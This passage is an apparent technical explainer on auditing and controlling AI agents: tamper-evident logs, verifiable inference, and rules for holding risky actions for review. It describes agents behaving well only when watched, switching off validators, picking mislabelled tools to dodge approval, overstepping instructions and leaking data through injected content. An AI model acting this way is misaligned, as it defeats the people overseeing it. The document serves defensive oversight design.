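Shared data can also spoil the comparison. The canary and the control group often use the same database, so the old version may read the new version's wrong postcodes and start failing too. The two groups would then look equally bad, and engineers could conclude that the new version is no worse than the old one. Google therefore recommends also checking results against fixed standards, such as a maximum acceptable failure rate.

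### Software that behaves differently while watched

The detection arithmetic assumes that a fault is as likely during the trial as after it. This fails if the software can recognise the trial. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Even if nobody programmed it to, an AI agent might learn in training to behave well when it expects a check. As with Google's policy change, $q$ would then be zero during the trial, so a longer trial would not help.

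A canary release is harder for an agent to recognise than a staging environment because its requests come from real customers. If engineers assign requests at random and remove clues such as version labels, the agent has little way of telling an early stage from a full release. Engineers can also keep checking random samples of its work after the full release. But an agent that behaves well until it gets an unusual opportunity, such as access to a large payment, may never get one while it handles only 5% of requests.

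## How an outside party can check what was committed

A company's customers and auditors usually see only what the company shows them. Suppose an agent changes a delivery address, a parcel goes to the wrong house, and the customer denies having asked for the change. The company produces a log that supports its account. The customer can't tell whether anyone edited the log after the parcel went missing. If the company also promised that a particular model reviews every change, the customer can't check whether that model ran.

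### A chain of three entries

A tamper-evident log relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers its own entry and the fingerprint before it. If $H$ is the hash function and $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ are the entries, the fingerprints are

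$$h_1 = H(e_1), \quad h_2 = H(h_1 \,\|\, e_2), \quad h_3 = H(h_2 \,\|\, e_3),$$

where $\|$ means joining two pieces of text. The table shows the effect of a later edit to the first entry that changes the customer number from 412 to 421. The four-character fingerprints are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer 412 asked for a new address | 7c1e | b09a |
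| 2. The agent changed the address | 3f52 | e4d7 |
| 3. The agent emailed a confirmation | a86b | 15c3 |

An auditor who saved the last fingerprint, a86b, before the edit can recompute the chain and will get 15c3 instead.

The auditor needs the saved copy because the company can edit an entry, recalculate every fingerprint, and present a chain with no visible fault. Outsiders can't rule out such changes from internal agent logs such as LogAct's either, since the company controls the permissions that protect the entries. The auditor also has to save fingerprints regularly. An auditor who had saved only 3f52 couldn't tell whether the company later replaced the third entry.

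### Checking one entry among millions

To check a single entry in a chain, the customer would have to work through every entry after it, most of which concern other people. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. With four entries whose fingerprints are $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the tree is

$$p = H(a \,\|\, b), \quad q = H(c \,\|\, d), \quad \text{root} = H(p \,\|\, q).$$

Suppose the customer has saved the root and wants to check the third entry. The customer calculates $c$ from the entry, and the company supplies $d$ and $p$. The customer then calculates $q$ and the root, and compares that root with the saved one. If the company has changed the third entry, $c$ will be different and the roots won't match. The two supplied fingerprints, called an inclusion proof, don't reveal the text of the other entries.

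Doubling the log adds one fingerprint to the proof, so the proof for a log with 80 million entries has about 27. *Right to History* (2026), which applies such logs to AI agents, cites earlier research that put the proof at 3 KB for a log of that size.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log only adds to an older one. If the company adds two more entries with a combined fingerprint $r$, the new root is

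$$H(\text{old root} \,\|\, r).$$

The company supplies $r$, and the auditor combines it with the old root. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries are unchanged.

### Certificate Transparency and split views

Certificate Transparency has used such trees on a large scale for years. A certificate is a digital document from an organisation called a certificate authority, confirming that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. A careless or dishonest authority could issue a certificate for a bank's website to a criminal. Certificate Transparency makes such a certificate hard to hide by putting certificates in public logs.

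*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) models how outside parties check a certificate log. The log's operator receives a certificate's details, returns a signed promise to add the certificate to the log, and then adds it. Monitors read the full log and can look for certificates that a website's owner never requested. Anyone can ask for an inclusion proof if they have a certificate, or a consistency proof if they have an old root.

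These proofs don't stop the operator from showing different logs to different parties, which is called a split view. The operator could show a bank's customers a log that contains the false certificate and the monitors one that doesn't. Both groups would receive valid proofs, because each log is consistent with its own earlier versions. In the parcel dispute, the company could show the customer a log that includes the address change and the auditor a log without it.

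The customer and the auditor can detect the split by comparing roots. If the company has signed two different roots for the same number of entries, the signatures prove that it kept two logs. *Right to History* describes consistency proofs as a guarantee that a log has not forked, but this holds only if the log's readers compare their roots.

In *VCT* (2026), a system for proving what a user and a model said to each other, the user's devices exchange roots that both the user and the server have signed. The paper considers it impractical for all users to audit one public log. VCT also needs different rules for detecting forks, because a conversation can branch legitimately when a user edits an earlier question, whereas two incompatible histories in an ordinary log usually mean that the operator has cheated.

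### Logs for agents' actions

*Right to History* said in February 2026 that nobody had yet applied transparent logs to agents' actions at the operating system level. Its system, PunkGo, records those actions in a Merkle tree. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) anchors an agent's audit trail on a blockchain. Publishing roots there makes it much harder to show different logs to different people, since everyone reads the same ledger. The paper also lists several open-source projects that offer tamper-evident logs or receipts for agents.

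*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) presents a more limited mechanism that produces signed receipts for individual policy decisions, such as whether a rule allowed an action. The paper measures whether a receipt survives a crash, and it describes the mechanism as a source of local evidence, not a system for public transparency. An outsider who relied on it would still need an independent place to store the roots.

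An action can go unrecorded in any of these logs. Major browsers address this problem for Certificate Transparency by rejecting certificates that lack a log's signed promise to record them, so an unlogged certificate is of little use to a criminal. An agent's email, however, reaches the customer whether or not the company logged it. A bank or software host could similarly discourage unlogged actions by requiring a log receipt before accepting an agent's request, but this is not yet common.

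### Four ways to check a computation

Suppose the company's log contains the entry "reviewing model approved the change", and the model ran on another provider's servers. An intact log shows that nobody has altered the entry since it was written, but not which model the provider ran. The provider has a reason to substitute a smaller model, which is cheaper to run. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a smaller model and a cruder version of the promised model among the substitutions that customers would struggle to notice.

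| Method | Who does the extra work | What the outsider still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Re-execution with a challenge window | Anyone who reruns the model | That a capable checker is watching and can object in time |
| Random spot checks | The checker, on a sample | That the provider can't predict the sample and fears the penalty |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The provider | The cryptography and the software that applies it |
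| Attested hardware | Almost nobody | The chip's maker and the chip's resistance to attack |

### Why a second run gives different numbers

The simplest check is to run the same model on the same input and compare the results. This usually works for ordinary software, but it often fails for a large model even if everyone is honest, because computers round the numbers they add, and the order of the additions affects the rounding.

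A computer that keeps three significant digits can get different results for 1,000 + 4 + 4 depending on the order in which it adds. Adding 1,000 and 4 first gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips (GPUs) keep more digits, but they split long sums into parts that run at the same time, and the split depends on the chip and its software. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) note in *TAO* that even repeated runs on one GPU can give slightly different outputs.

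A tiny difference between two runs matters when two words are almost equally likely to come next. One run may choose "approve" and the other "reject", and all the text that follows may then differ. Many services choose words partly at random, so a checker also needs to know the random numbers they used.

Providers could force every machine to add numbers in the same order. Yao and colleagues object that this gives up well-tested software and slows down hardware designed to work in parallel, so they accept small differences in the results instead.

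### Re-execution with a challenge window

In TAO, the model's owner first publishes a Merkle root of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and another of its operations. The owner also measures how much each operation's result varies between types of GPU and sets tolerances accordingly. A request then goes through these steps:

1. The provider runs the model, publishes fingerprints of the input and output, and leaves a deposit.
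2. During the challenge window, anyone may rerun the model. If nobody objects before the window closes, the result becomes final and the provider gets paid.
3. If a challenger's result differs by more than the tolerance, the provider divides the computation into parts and publishes fingerprints of what went into and came out of each one. The challenger picks the first part whose output is wrong.
4. They divide that part again and continue until one operation remains. With 4,096 operations and eight parts per round, this takes four rounds.
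5. A mathematical limit on rounding error, or a vote by a small committee that reruns the operation, settles the dispute. The loser forfeits money.

The output is provisional until the window closes, so the end of the window is the commit point for the payment. But if the company has already sent an email based on the output, a successful challenge can only punish the provider.

TAO adds 0.3% to the time a provider takes to answer with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, when nobody challenges the result. Each challenger has to run the whole model again, so they need comparable hardware. They also need a copy of the model, so the method best suits models with public weights. Yao and colleagues ran the models in a more precise number format than most commercial services use, so the overhead and the tolerances might differ in practice.

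Tolerances leave some room for cheating. Yao and colleagues tried to change the model's chosen word with alterations small enough to pass the check. No attack succeeded against the measured tolerances, even when they were tripled. Against the looser mathematical limits, up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded, rising to 12.6% with the most cautious version of those limits. The committee is therefore important, and most of its members have to be honest. The tests on Qwen3-8B changed one word at a time, and an attacker who only needed to change any one of hundreds of words would have more chances.

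### How long the window should be

Arbitrum and similar networks typically leave a week for challenges. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AGNT2*, propose a blockchain system on which agents would hire and pay each other, and argue that existing windows "inherit human-financial assumptions". Their own window is one hour. They derive it from the time an honest checker's software needs:

- one to five minutes to fetch the data
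- less than a minute to rerun the transactions
- less than a minute to prepare a proof of the error
- less than five minutes to get the proof onto the blockchain

This comes to 12 minutes at most, so an hour leaves a fivefold margin. No step requires a person.

The argument is strongest for money. With a seven-day window, a service that earns $100 an hour would have up to $16,800 awaiting final settlement. With a one-hour window, it would have up to $100. Agents that make many small payments could hardly work with a week's income tied up.

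The shorter challenge window does not make agents faster. Ruan and Zhang expect an agent's task to involve a chain of 10 to more than 100 calls. Waiting for the window to close after each of ten calls would take 70 days with the longer window and ten hours with the shorter one, and both are too slow. AGNT2 therefore gives agents a result within about two seconds and lets them continue while it is still open to challenge. The shorter window does reduce the time during which a challenge could undo work that others have built on.

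The right window length also depends on what could delay the checker. AGNT2 allows four hours for disputes over private payment channels between two agents, because both agents' machines may be offline at once. For its one-hour window, AGNT2 assumes normal congestion, but a cheat could flood the blockchain or bribe its operators to keep a challenge out. A long outage would have a similar effect. A checker running only in the region worst hit by Google Cloud's June 2025 failure could have missed the whole window.

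Some errors need a person to catch them. The customer may not discover the wrong address until a parcel fails to arrive three days later. AGNT2's challenges cover only errors that a rerun can expose, such as a payment released in the wrong order. Ruan and Zhang say that rerunning can't audit a language model that chooses words at random, and they leave disputes over the quality of its work to future research. They also haven't built the part of the system that would judge challenges, so nobody has tested whether an hour is enough.

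Seven days is therefore probably too long for disputes that software can detect and settle automatically, if several independent checkers are watching. This depends more on the type of error than on whether the customer is an agent.

### Spot checks and penalties

If rerunning every result is too expensive, a checker can rerun a random sample. Suppose it checks 5% of results, choosing each independently, and always recognises a false one. If the provider has returned 20 false results, the chance of catching at least one is

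$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

With 100 false results, the chance of detection rises to 99.4%. Checks will soon catch a provider that routinely substitutes a cheaper model, but a provider that cheats once has a 95% chance of going undetected.

To deter a single cheat, the penalty has to make up for the low chance of detection. Let $g$ be the gain from cheating and $F$ the penalty, and suppose a provider that is caught also loses the gain. Cheating doesn't pay on average if

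$$0.95g - 0.05F < 0,$$

which means that $F$ must exceed $19g$. In the model used by Yao and colleagues, a provider keeps the gain even when it is caught, so the penalty has to exceed 20 times the gain.

False alarms make matters worse. If the chance of punishing a cheat is $d$ and the chance of wrongly punishing an honest provider is $\epsilon$, their formula becomes

$$F > \frac{g}{d - \epsilon}.$$

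If a cheating provider is penalized with probability $d = 5\%$ and an honest one with probability $\epsilon = 1\%$, the penalty has to exceed 25 times the gain from cheating to deter it. Honest providers then lose an average of a quarter of that gain on every result. TAO raised no false alarms in tests on 1,000 inputs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

If a provider saves one cent per answer by running a smaller model, a penalty of 20 cents is enough. If someone bribes the provider $50,000 to approve one fraudulent payment, the penalty has to exceed $950,000, and the provider must deposit that much beforehand. Spot checks therefore suit frequent, low-value work. They also have to be unpredictable, and the checker should choose the sample only after the provider has committed to its answers.

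A checker can also sample part of the computation behind a single answer. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), from the blockchain company Offchain Labs, the provider publishes one fingerprint of the model's weights and another of all the internal values the model calculated for a query. The checker picks a random point near the output and follows one path back through the model. At each step, the provider reveals the values and weights involved, and the checker confirms that each value follows from the ones before it.

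For Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, committing to the internal values took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.4 milliseconds. An older zero-knowledge system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to produce a proof for the same model. However, the sampled path is larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 KB for the zkLLM proof.

Arbitrum Foundation's *The agent economy has a verification problem* acknowledges that a path check can't give certainty about any one answer, though the chance of detecting cheating grows over repeated queries. It reports that none of the researchers' attacks produced a convincing forgery across millions of paths. The foundation promotes the network that Offchain Labs built, so independent tests would be stronger evidence. Substituting a different model is easy to catch because it changes values almost everywhere. A provider that ran the right model but altered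 a few values would probably be harder to catch, because most paths might miss them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that a computation followed stated rules without revealing private inputs, such as the weights of a commercial model. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the weights. It then translates the computation into equations over whole numbers and proves that it knows values that satisfy all of them.

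Much of a model's work is adding up long lists of products. A method called sumcheck lets the checker confirm such a total without adding up the list. In each round, the checker sends a random number and the provider has to give a matching answer. Each round halves the part of the sum still in question, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. A provider that started with a false total would almost certainly fail. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the provider shows that each input and its output appear together in an agreed table.

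Checking a proof takes seconds or less, but producing one used to be very slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B. It also repeats an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights if it made a new proof for each token. According to Xia and colleagues, recent systems prove the whole answer at once instead.

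| System | Model | Reported speed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for one pass over 2,048 tokens | One A100 GPU |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270 million | 86 tokens per minute | Server without a GPU |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens per second | One H100 GPU |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 110 tokens per second | One H100 GPU |

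The figures come from different hardware and settings, so they support only a rough comparison. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that, by 12 August, Attestable had not said which proof system it used or published anything that would let outsiders repeat its benchmarks.

Anthropic released FlashProve, its prototype for provable inference, in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two examples of what such proofs could reveal: a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money, and an attacker who tampers with the text on its way to the user. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports a speed of 110 tokens per second, at which a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 seconds. This speed is less impressive than Maverick's size suggests, because the model uses only a small part of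 its weights for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. The code is public, so others can test it.

At that overhead, proving a random 1% of answers would increase a provider's computation by 70% to 95%. Proving every answer would make sense only for decisions worth far more than the computation used to make them.

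A valid proof shows that the provider ran the model it committed to, but that may not be the model the customer expects. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider keeps a model's advertised structure and number of weights but chooses weights that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model. A customer who wants a particular model therefore needs to know that the published fingerprint belongs to it, for instance because independent testers evaluated the same weights. Most proofs also require the provider to convert the model's numbers to a simpler format first, so the customer should ask whether the testers evaluated the converted version.

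### Attested hardware

Attested hardware runs a program in a protected part of a chip that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the loaded program and signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The outside party compares this fingerprint with that of the approved program.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) combines this with a Merkle log. For each grant application, an outsider can verify five things:

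- The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
- The chip loaded the approved model, scoring rules and instructions.
- Nobody changed the evaluation after the model wrote it.
- The model evaluated the file that the applicant submitted.
- A trusted clock dated the evaluation before any dispute began.

Running a model on attested hardware costs about as much as ordinary computing. Phala's *Google* (2026), a listing for Google's Gemma 4 31B on such hardware, charges $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.46 per million written, including a signed receipt. A review that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500 would cost about a twentieth of a cent. If the price rose in proportion to FlashProve's overhead, a proof of the same review would cost about 4 or 5 cents. That is trivial for a $50,000 payment, but proofs for a million routine reviews would cost roughly $40,000 to $50,000.

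The method's weakness is the trust it requires. Xia and colleagues point out that the customer depends on the chip's maker and on the design of its protected area. Yao and colleagues add the risk of side channels, where an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing or power use. According to noze, the guarantee for Nvidia's H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This exclusion is serious when the provider is under suspicion, because the provider has physical access to the machine.

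A provider could attest every answer and also prove a random sample of them. If it ran a cheaper model and forged the attestation, it could not produce a valid proof if that answer was sampled. This would keep overhead low and give some protection against a compromised chip, although a single forgery would probably still go undetected.

### A valid proof of a wrong decision

If the provider proves that the promised reviewing model read the customer's message and answered "approve", that establishes only one of the four meanings of "verifiable", namely that the computation ran as claimed. The proof would still be valid if the model approved the change for the wrong customer, or if the message was forged or contained an instruction that misled the model. In Noma's GitLost test, a proof would have confirmed that the intended model wrote the comment that leaked the private file.

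Proofs of this kind also don't cover what happens after the model's output. Other software turns an answer such as "approve" into a database update and an email, and it could update the wrong record. To link the answer to the update, the log entry for the update needs to include the answer's fingerprint. The outsider also needs evidence of what changed, preferably from someone other than the company. A bank's signed receipt for a payment would be enough, but many services offer nothing comparable.

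In AGNT2, the software that signs an agent's answers checks only their format, so it signs a wrong answer if it is formatted correctly. Ruan and Zhang suggest adding a second agent to verify the content. An outsider could also check that the second agent ran, but would again learn only what it concluded. To settle the parcel dispute, the customer and the company would have to look at the original message and work out who sent it.

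## Which agent actions can run at once and which should wait

Logs and proofs let outsiders check a commitment after it happens, but an agent's operator must also decide beforehand which actions may take effect immediately and which must wait for a check. Irreversible actions need to wait, but they are rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own model, Claude, judged that only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls appeared irreversible.

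### The case for acting first

In *GOEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that people should usually judge what an agent has done, not what it proposes to do. The proposal is often code, which even programmers find hard to check, while the result may be obvious at a glance. Someone who can't follow a script for sorting photos can still see whether the photos ended up in the right folders.

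Letting an agent act before the user reviews the action makes sense only if mistakes can be undone or do little harm, so the GoEx system offers an undo where it can. For a database, it can keep the transaction open until the user accepts the result, which guarantees the undo but slows the database down. Alternatively, it can commit at once and rely on a second command, written by a language model, to reverse the first. Where no undo exists, GoEx limits the damage by restricting which services the agent can reach. For example, a user might let the agent order a pizza, at the risk of it going to the wrong address, but not let it access their bank account.

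Patil and colleagues concede that checking the process might be better for an audit report. A wrong report can look just like a correct one.

### The case for waiting

An undo helps only if someone notices the mistake and the repair works. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the reports that gave the relevant details, 40% involved harm that nobody could fully repair, and in 68% the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83%, which gives some support for checking afterwards. Because people mostly report bad outcomes, these percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use.

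Some repairs also don't remove the harm. Patil and colleagues count deleting a Slack message as undoing it, but people may have read it first. In their main example, an assistant sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. An outbox like Cordon's could have stopped that email.

### Seeing the result before it counts

Later systems combined parts of both positions. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, which lets the agent change files freely but keeps the changes in a staging area until the user commits them. The agent also sees a summary of what each command changed. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes.

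*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, which moves the judgment to a separate model. Caper runs each command in a sandbox without network access and gives the model a short report of what happened. If the model approves, Caper keeps the sandbox's new state. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

The command "make clean", for example, may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, because a separate file defines what it does. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks with damage hidden this way, each paired with a harmless version that used the same request and command. Caper blocked the command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and 1.0% of the harmless ones. Without the report, the same model blocked it in 61.8% of the harmless tasks, and asking the model to predict the effects did not lower that figure. This is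 good evidence that results are easier to judge than code, at least for a model.

The test also supports checking before the commit. Harm remained in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in 35.3% with YoloFS, where the agent had to undo its own damage. But the test apparently left out the person who would normally review YoloFS's staged changes.

Neither system can test an action's effect on the outside world in advance. Patil and colleagues suggest that services offer "dry runs", which preview an action without carrying it out, but many services do not. When no dry run is available, the operator still has to choose between acting and waiting.

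### A rule for holding an action

The choice depends on six quantities:

- $p$ is the chance that the action is wrong.
- $q$ is the share of wrong actions that the check catches.
- $R$ is the loss left after the best repair, including the cost of the repair.
- $c$ is the cost of the check and the delay.
- $f$ is the share of right actions that the check refuses.
- $V$ is the value of a right action.

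Running the action at once is worth, on average,

$$(1-p)V - pR.$$

Holding it for a check is worth

$$(1-p)(1-f)V - p(1-q)R - c,$$

because the check refuses some right actions, misses some wrong ones, and costs money either way. Holding is better when

$$pqR > c + f(1-p)V.$$

The left side is the loss the check prevents, and the right side is the loss it causes, including the loss from refusing correct actions.

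Suppose $p$ = 2%, $q$ = 80%, $c$ = $2, $f$ = 1% and $V$ = $200. The left side is then $0.016R$, and the right side is $2 + $1.96 = $3.96. Holding is therefore worthwhile once $R$ exceeds about $248.

The check still misses a fifth of wrong actions, so with these numbers, holding also loses money on average once $R$ exceeds about $48,000. Above that amount, the agent should not take the action at all unless the operator finds a much better check.

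The rule assumes that a refused action loses its whole value, but the agent often tries another way, so less is lost. A model can also check actions for far less than $2. Caper's costs about two cents per task and typically takes 3.2 seconds per command. With that cost and Caper's measured rates, the threshold falls to about $117, nearly all of it due to refusals.

### How much people catch

Claude Code traditionally asked its user to approve each command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates alone do not prove that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of requests if 2% were wrong.

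Anthropic got better evidence from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code. Partway through, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic was also making the case for its automated alternative.

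If a person catches 13.6% of wrong actions and the other numbers stay the same, holding an action for review is worth the cost only above about $1,460. At 5%, the threshold is nearly $4,000. Sending people many small requests therefore makes their review of the large ones less useful.

Fewer, more informative approval requests may work better. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show only a raw command on one line. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. The study suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action.

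Many users move towards checking actions afterwards as they gain experience. In data from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

### How much models catch

In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model reviews risky actions in place of the user. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. The reviewer also caught 83% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, and it blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

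*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results than Anthropic's when the user's request was vague, such as a request to delete old experiment files without saying whose. Claude Code's checker caught 46% of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorized, Qwen Code's 20% and Codex's 7%. The three checkers also blocked 10% to 37% of permitted actions. The difference from Anthropic's results is understandable, because 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that neither the request nor the tools' output had stated.

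When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the checkers caught 74% to 92% of the same actions and blocked only 2% to 3% of permitted ones. If the other numbers in the example stay the same, the threshold for holding an action falls from $8,000–$16,000 to $320–$530. Using a stronger model did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code, so an operator would probably gain more by writing down what the agent may touch than by switching to a stronger model.

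There is less evidence on how well models judge reversibility. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) used AI to help sort 536 tools into five classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving AI-proposed ratings. Only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the originals, and 67 were stricter. The disagreement was partly over whether to count effects such as someone else seeing the change. Neither set of ratings is known to be right, so the comparison does not measure accuracy, but it suggests that a rating means little unless its assumptions are stated.

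Anthropic found that when its checker missed a dangerous action, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Reversibility may therefore be easier to judge than user consent.

Knowing that an action is reversible can also make an agent less careful. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested 13 agents that had incomplete information and could take an action that could be undone. In one set-up, four of them acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often than when the action was irreversible. An operator who measures $p$ on irreversible actions may therefore underestimate it for reversible ones.

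Reversibility is also a poor rule by itself. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) blocked any change that could not be undone well enough, according to a handwritten table. Across six models and three types of customer service, average task scores improved in only eight of 18 combinations. One of the stronger models had its score on retail tasks fall from 0.38 to 0.17. A possible explanation, based on the holding rule, is that a strong agent has a low $p$, so blocking it mostly stops correct actions. The scores do not measure how much harm the blocks prevented.

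### Where nine kinds of action belong

The table applies the two thresholds from the example, $248 and about $48,000. The losses are invented, and a real operator would estimate all six quantities for each kind of action.

| Action | Example | Loss after repair | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private read | Look up a customer's address | $0 if nothing leaves | Run at once |
| Local edit | Change a copy of a delivery schedule | $1 | Run at once |
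| Database write | Change one address and keep the old one | $40 | Run at once |
| Refundable booking | Reserve a hotel with a $50 cancellation fee | $50 | Run at once |
| Email | Send a customer's details to an outside address | $2,000 | Hold for a check |
| Payment | Pay a new supplier | $5,000 | Hold for a check |
| Permission change | Make another account an administrator | $30,000 | Hold for a person |
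| Deletion of backups | Delete the only recent copy | $500,000 | Keep out of the agent's reach |
| Edit to the log or validator | Switch off a check | No clear limit | Keep out of the agent's reach |

A private read changes nothing, and an agent needs so many that delaying each one would slow all its work. A local edit is safe to run because the original still exists. Auto mode allows private reads without a check, along with local edits to files inside the user's project.

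If the agent writes a wrong address to the database, the company can restore the old one, but it may have to pay for a misdirected parcel. The write would belong in a different group if the agent rewrote thousands of records or nobody had saved the old values. The agent can book the hotel at once, as it would with Atomix, because the cancellation fee limits the loss. After free or cheap cancellation ends, the same booking belongs with the payments.

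Nobody can recall the email once it is sent, and holding it in an outbox has little downside beyond the delay. But some irreversible actions do little harm even when they go wrong. If the agent sends "We have received your message" to the wrong customer, the loss is close to zero, so the rule would let it send such messages at once. A payment can be recovered only if the recipient cooperates, so $R$ is close to the full amount, but small payments could still run at once, up to a total limit.

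A permission change is harder to reverse than it looks, because revoking access does not undo what somebody did with it. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access in class R3, which requires approval each time. A person is a reasonable choice of approver because such requests should be rare enough to get proper attention.

Deleting a backup removes the means of repairing other mistakes, so it raises $R$ for every action that depended on that backup. The remedies, both of which PocketOS lacked, are a key that the agent cannot reach and a delay before the deletion becomes final.

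An edit to the log or the validator is worse because it affects later checks. If the agent switches a check off, $q$ falls from 80% to zero for everything that follows. No estimate for that edit alone can capture the loss, so the agent should not be able to edit the log or the validator.

### Small actions that add up

Suppose an agent issues $20 refunds, and each correct refund is worth $5 in goodwill. Checking a refund would prevent an average loss of 32 cents and cost just over $2, so under the rule each refund goes through unchecked. But if the agent has misread the refund policy, it may get 1,000 refunds wrong in the same way. Treated as one action, the batch has an $R$ of $20,000 and a $V$ of $5,000. If one $2 check can cover the whole batch, it prevents an average loss of $320 at a cost of about $51.

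The operator should therefore apply the rule to all actions that could go wrong together. A simple way to do this is to keep a running total, so that once the agent has issued $250 in refunds, the next refund waits. Separate totals for each agent would fail if one agent could pass work to ten others. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) proposes a shared budget that agents divide when they delegate. An action with an uncertain outcome stays charged to the budget, so a lost reply does not free the same money to be spent again.

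Financial harm is easier to add up than other kinds of harm. Wu and colleagues warn that an attacker could split a harmful change across several commands so that Caper treats each one as harmless, but they did not test this.

### An undo that nobody has tried

The rule depends on $R$, and $R$ depends on the repair working. Suppose a mistaken deletion would cost $10,000, the repair costs $20, and the repair works with probability $u$. Then

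$$R = 20 + (1-u) \times 10{,}000.$$

If the repair works 99% of the time, $R$ is $120 and the agent can act at once. If it works 90% of the time, $R$ is $1,020 and the deletion should wait. The threshold is a success rate of about 97.7%, and an operator who has never tried the repair cannot know whether it meets that threshold.

Waghmare and Sufi tested several repairs. Restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's edit, but it also erased any later edits by a colleague. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row somebody had added later. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so the repair would have passed a simple comparison.

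GoEx records which model-written undo commands have worked, on the principle that the model may be "wrong at most once", but that one failure could be the $10,000 deletion. GoEx can also test an undo on a small database that the model generates, but that database could easily omit the colleague's row. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that undoing external effects is especially rare and that the benchmarks that most need to score rollback do not score it.

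### Reading that gives something away

The table assigns private reads zero loss only if no data leaves the system. A web request can itself disclose data, as speculative searches do, and in GitLost a permitted read led to a leak through a public comment. The loss from a read therefore depends on what the agent can do next, and the loss from a web request depends on what the agent has already read.

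Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that takes this history into account. Once the agent has read data, the guard requires approval for any request that could send data to an unapproved destination. The test used recorded runs from two benchmarks, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. The guard would have paused all 29 of these actions, while a rule requiring approval only for writes would have paused 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard raised approval requests only from 1,895 to 1,904. Because the runs were recordings, the test cannot show whether a person would have refused the harmful actions.

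### An agent that looks for the wrong label

In the rule, $p$ and $q$ are averages over ordinary actions, so they stop applying if the agent picks actions because the check handles them badly. Waghmare and Sufi compared their classes with the labels that publishers attach to their own tools. Of 481 tools, 20 would run without approval under the publishers' labels but need approval under the new classes. An agent trying to avoid approval would need to find only one of these 20, even though an agent choosing tools at random would seldom use one.

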